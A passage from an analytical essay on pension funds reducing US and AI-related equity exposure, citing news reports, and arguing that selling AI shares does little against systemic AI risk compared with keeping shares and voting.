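The funds explained this mainly by high prices and the growing weight of a few companies. 金融界's *全球超级养老金集体减配美股* (2026), a fuller Chinese account of the Financial Times report, quotes a manager at Australian Retirement Trust who thought AI valuations were somewhat high but did not expect a crash like the dot-com one. An executive at La Caisse called AI risk the most important factor in deciding where to hold shares. Both were discussing how to spread a fund's investments, not how labs should test their models.

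AI is only part of the explanation. Australian Retirement Trust had already held slightly fewer US shares than its benchmark for years (The Star's *Australia pensions shift focus from US*, 2025). AustralianSuper, the country's largest pension fund, planned to hold fewer global shares because technology valuations were high and borrowing to pay for AI was growing fast (Slashdot's *Australia's Biggest Pension Fund To Cut Global Stocks Allocation on AI Concerns*).

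Another survey covered 167 pension institutions managing a total of €4.7 trillion. About three quarters had moved up to 10% of their assets out of the United States, for reasons including the Trump administration's policies and the US budget deficit, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球养老金巨头，加速撤离美国资产* (2026).

Other funds are still working out how much AI they own. The Los Angeles County pension fund estimated that 8% to 19% of its holdings were related to AI, 华尔街见闻 reported in September. The chief investment officer of New York City's retirement systems turned down a private equity fund for holding too much AI. The Chinese portal Sina reported in October that Ohio's pension fund for school employees planned a full review of its AI exposure. Yet an analysis of about 50 large pension funds found that, on average, their AI exposure was almost the same as their benchmarks'. At CalPERS, California's public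 pension fund and the country's largest, exposure above the benchmark had been growing, mainly through big unlisted companies.

When an investor sells shares in an AI company, another investor buys them, and the company's plans, budget and safety tests stay the same. Heavy selling could lower the share price and make it more expensive for the company to raise money, but managers would have no way to tell whether the sellers feared an accident or thought the shares were overpriced.

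Selling AI shares makes sense if they are overpriced, but it is a poor response to a danger that threatens the whole economy. A fund that moves money from Nvidia into European banks avoids much of the loss if AI profits disappoint, but if an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down payments, the banks will suffer too. A fund worried mainly about such an attack would have more reason to keep its Nvidia shares and use the votes that come with them.

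Selling slightly reduces what a fund would lose from slower AI development, but it also leaves the fund with fewer votes at the companies that determine how fast AI develops. If People's Pension's US shares have the same mix as the S&P 500, AI-related American companies make up about 24% of its global shares, compared with 31% of the world index. By the simplest of the earlier estimates, a one-year delay to all AI profits would then cost the fund 1.8% of the value of its global shares, instead of 2.3% at the index weight.
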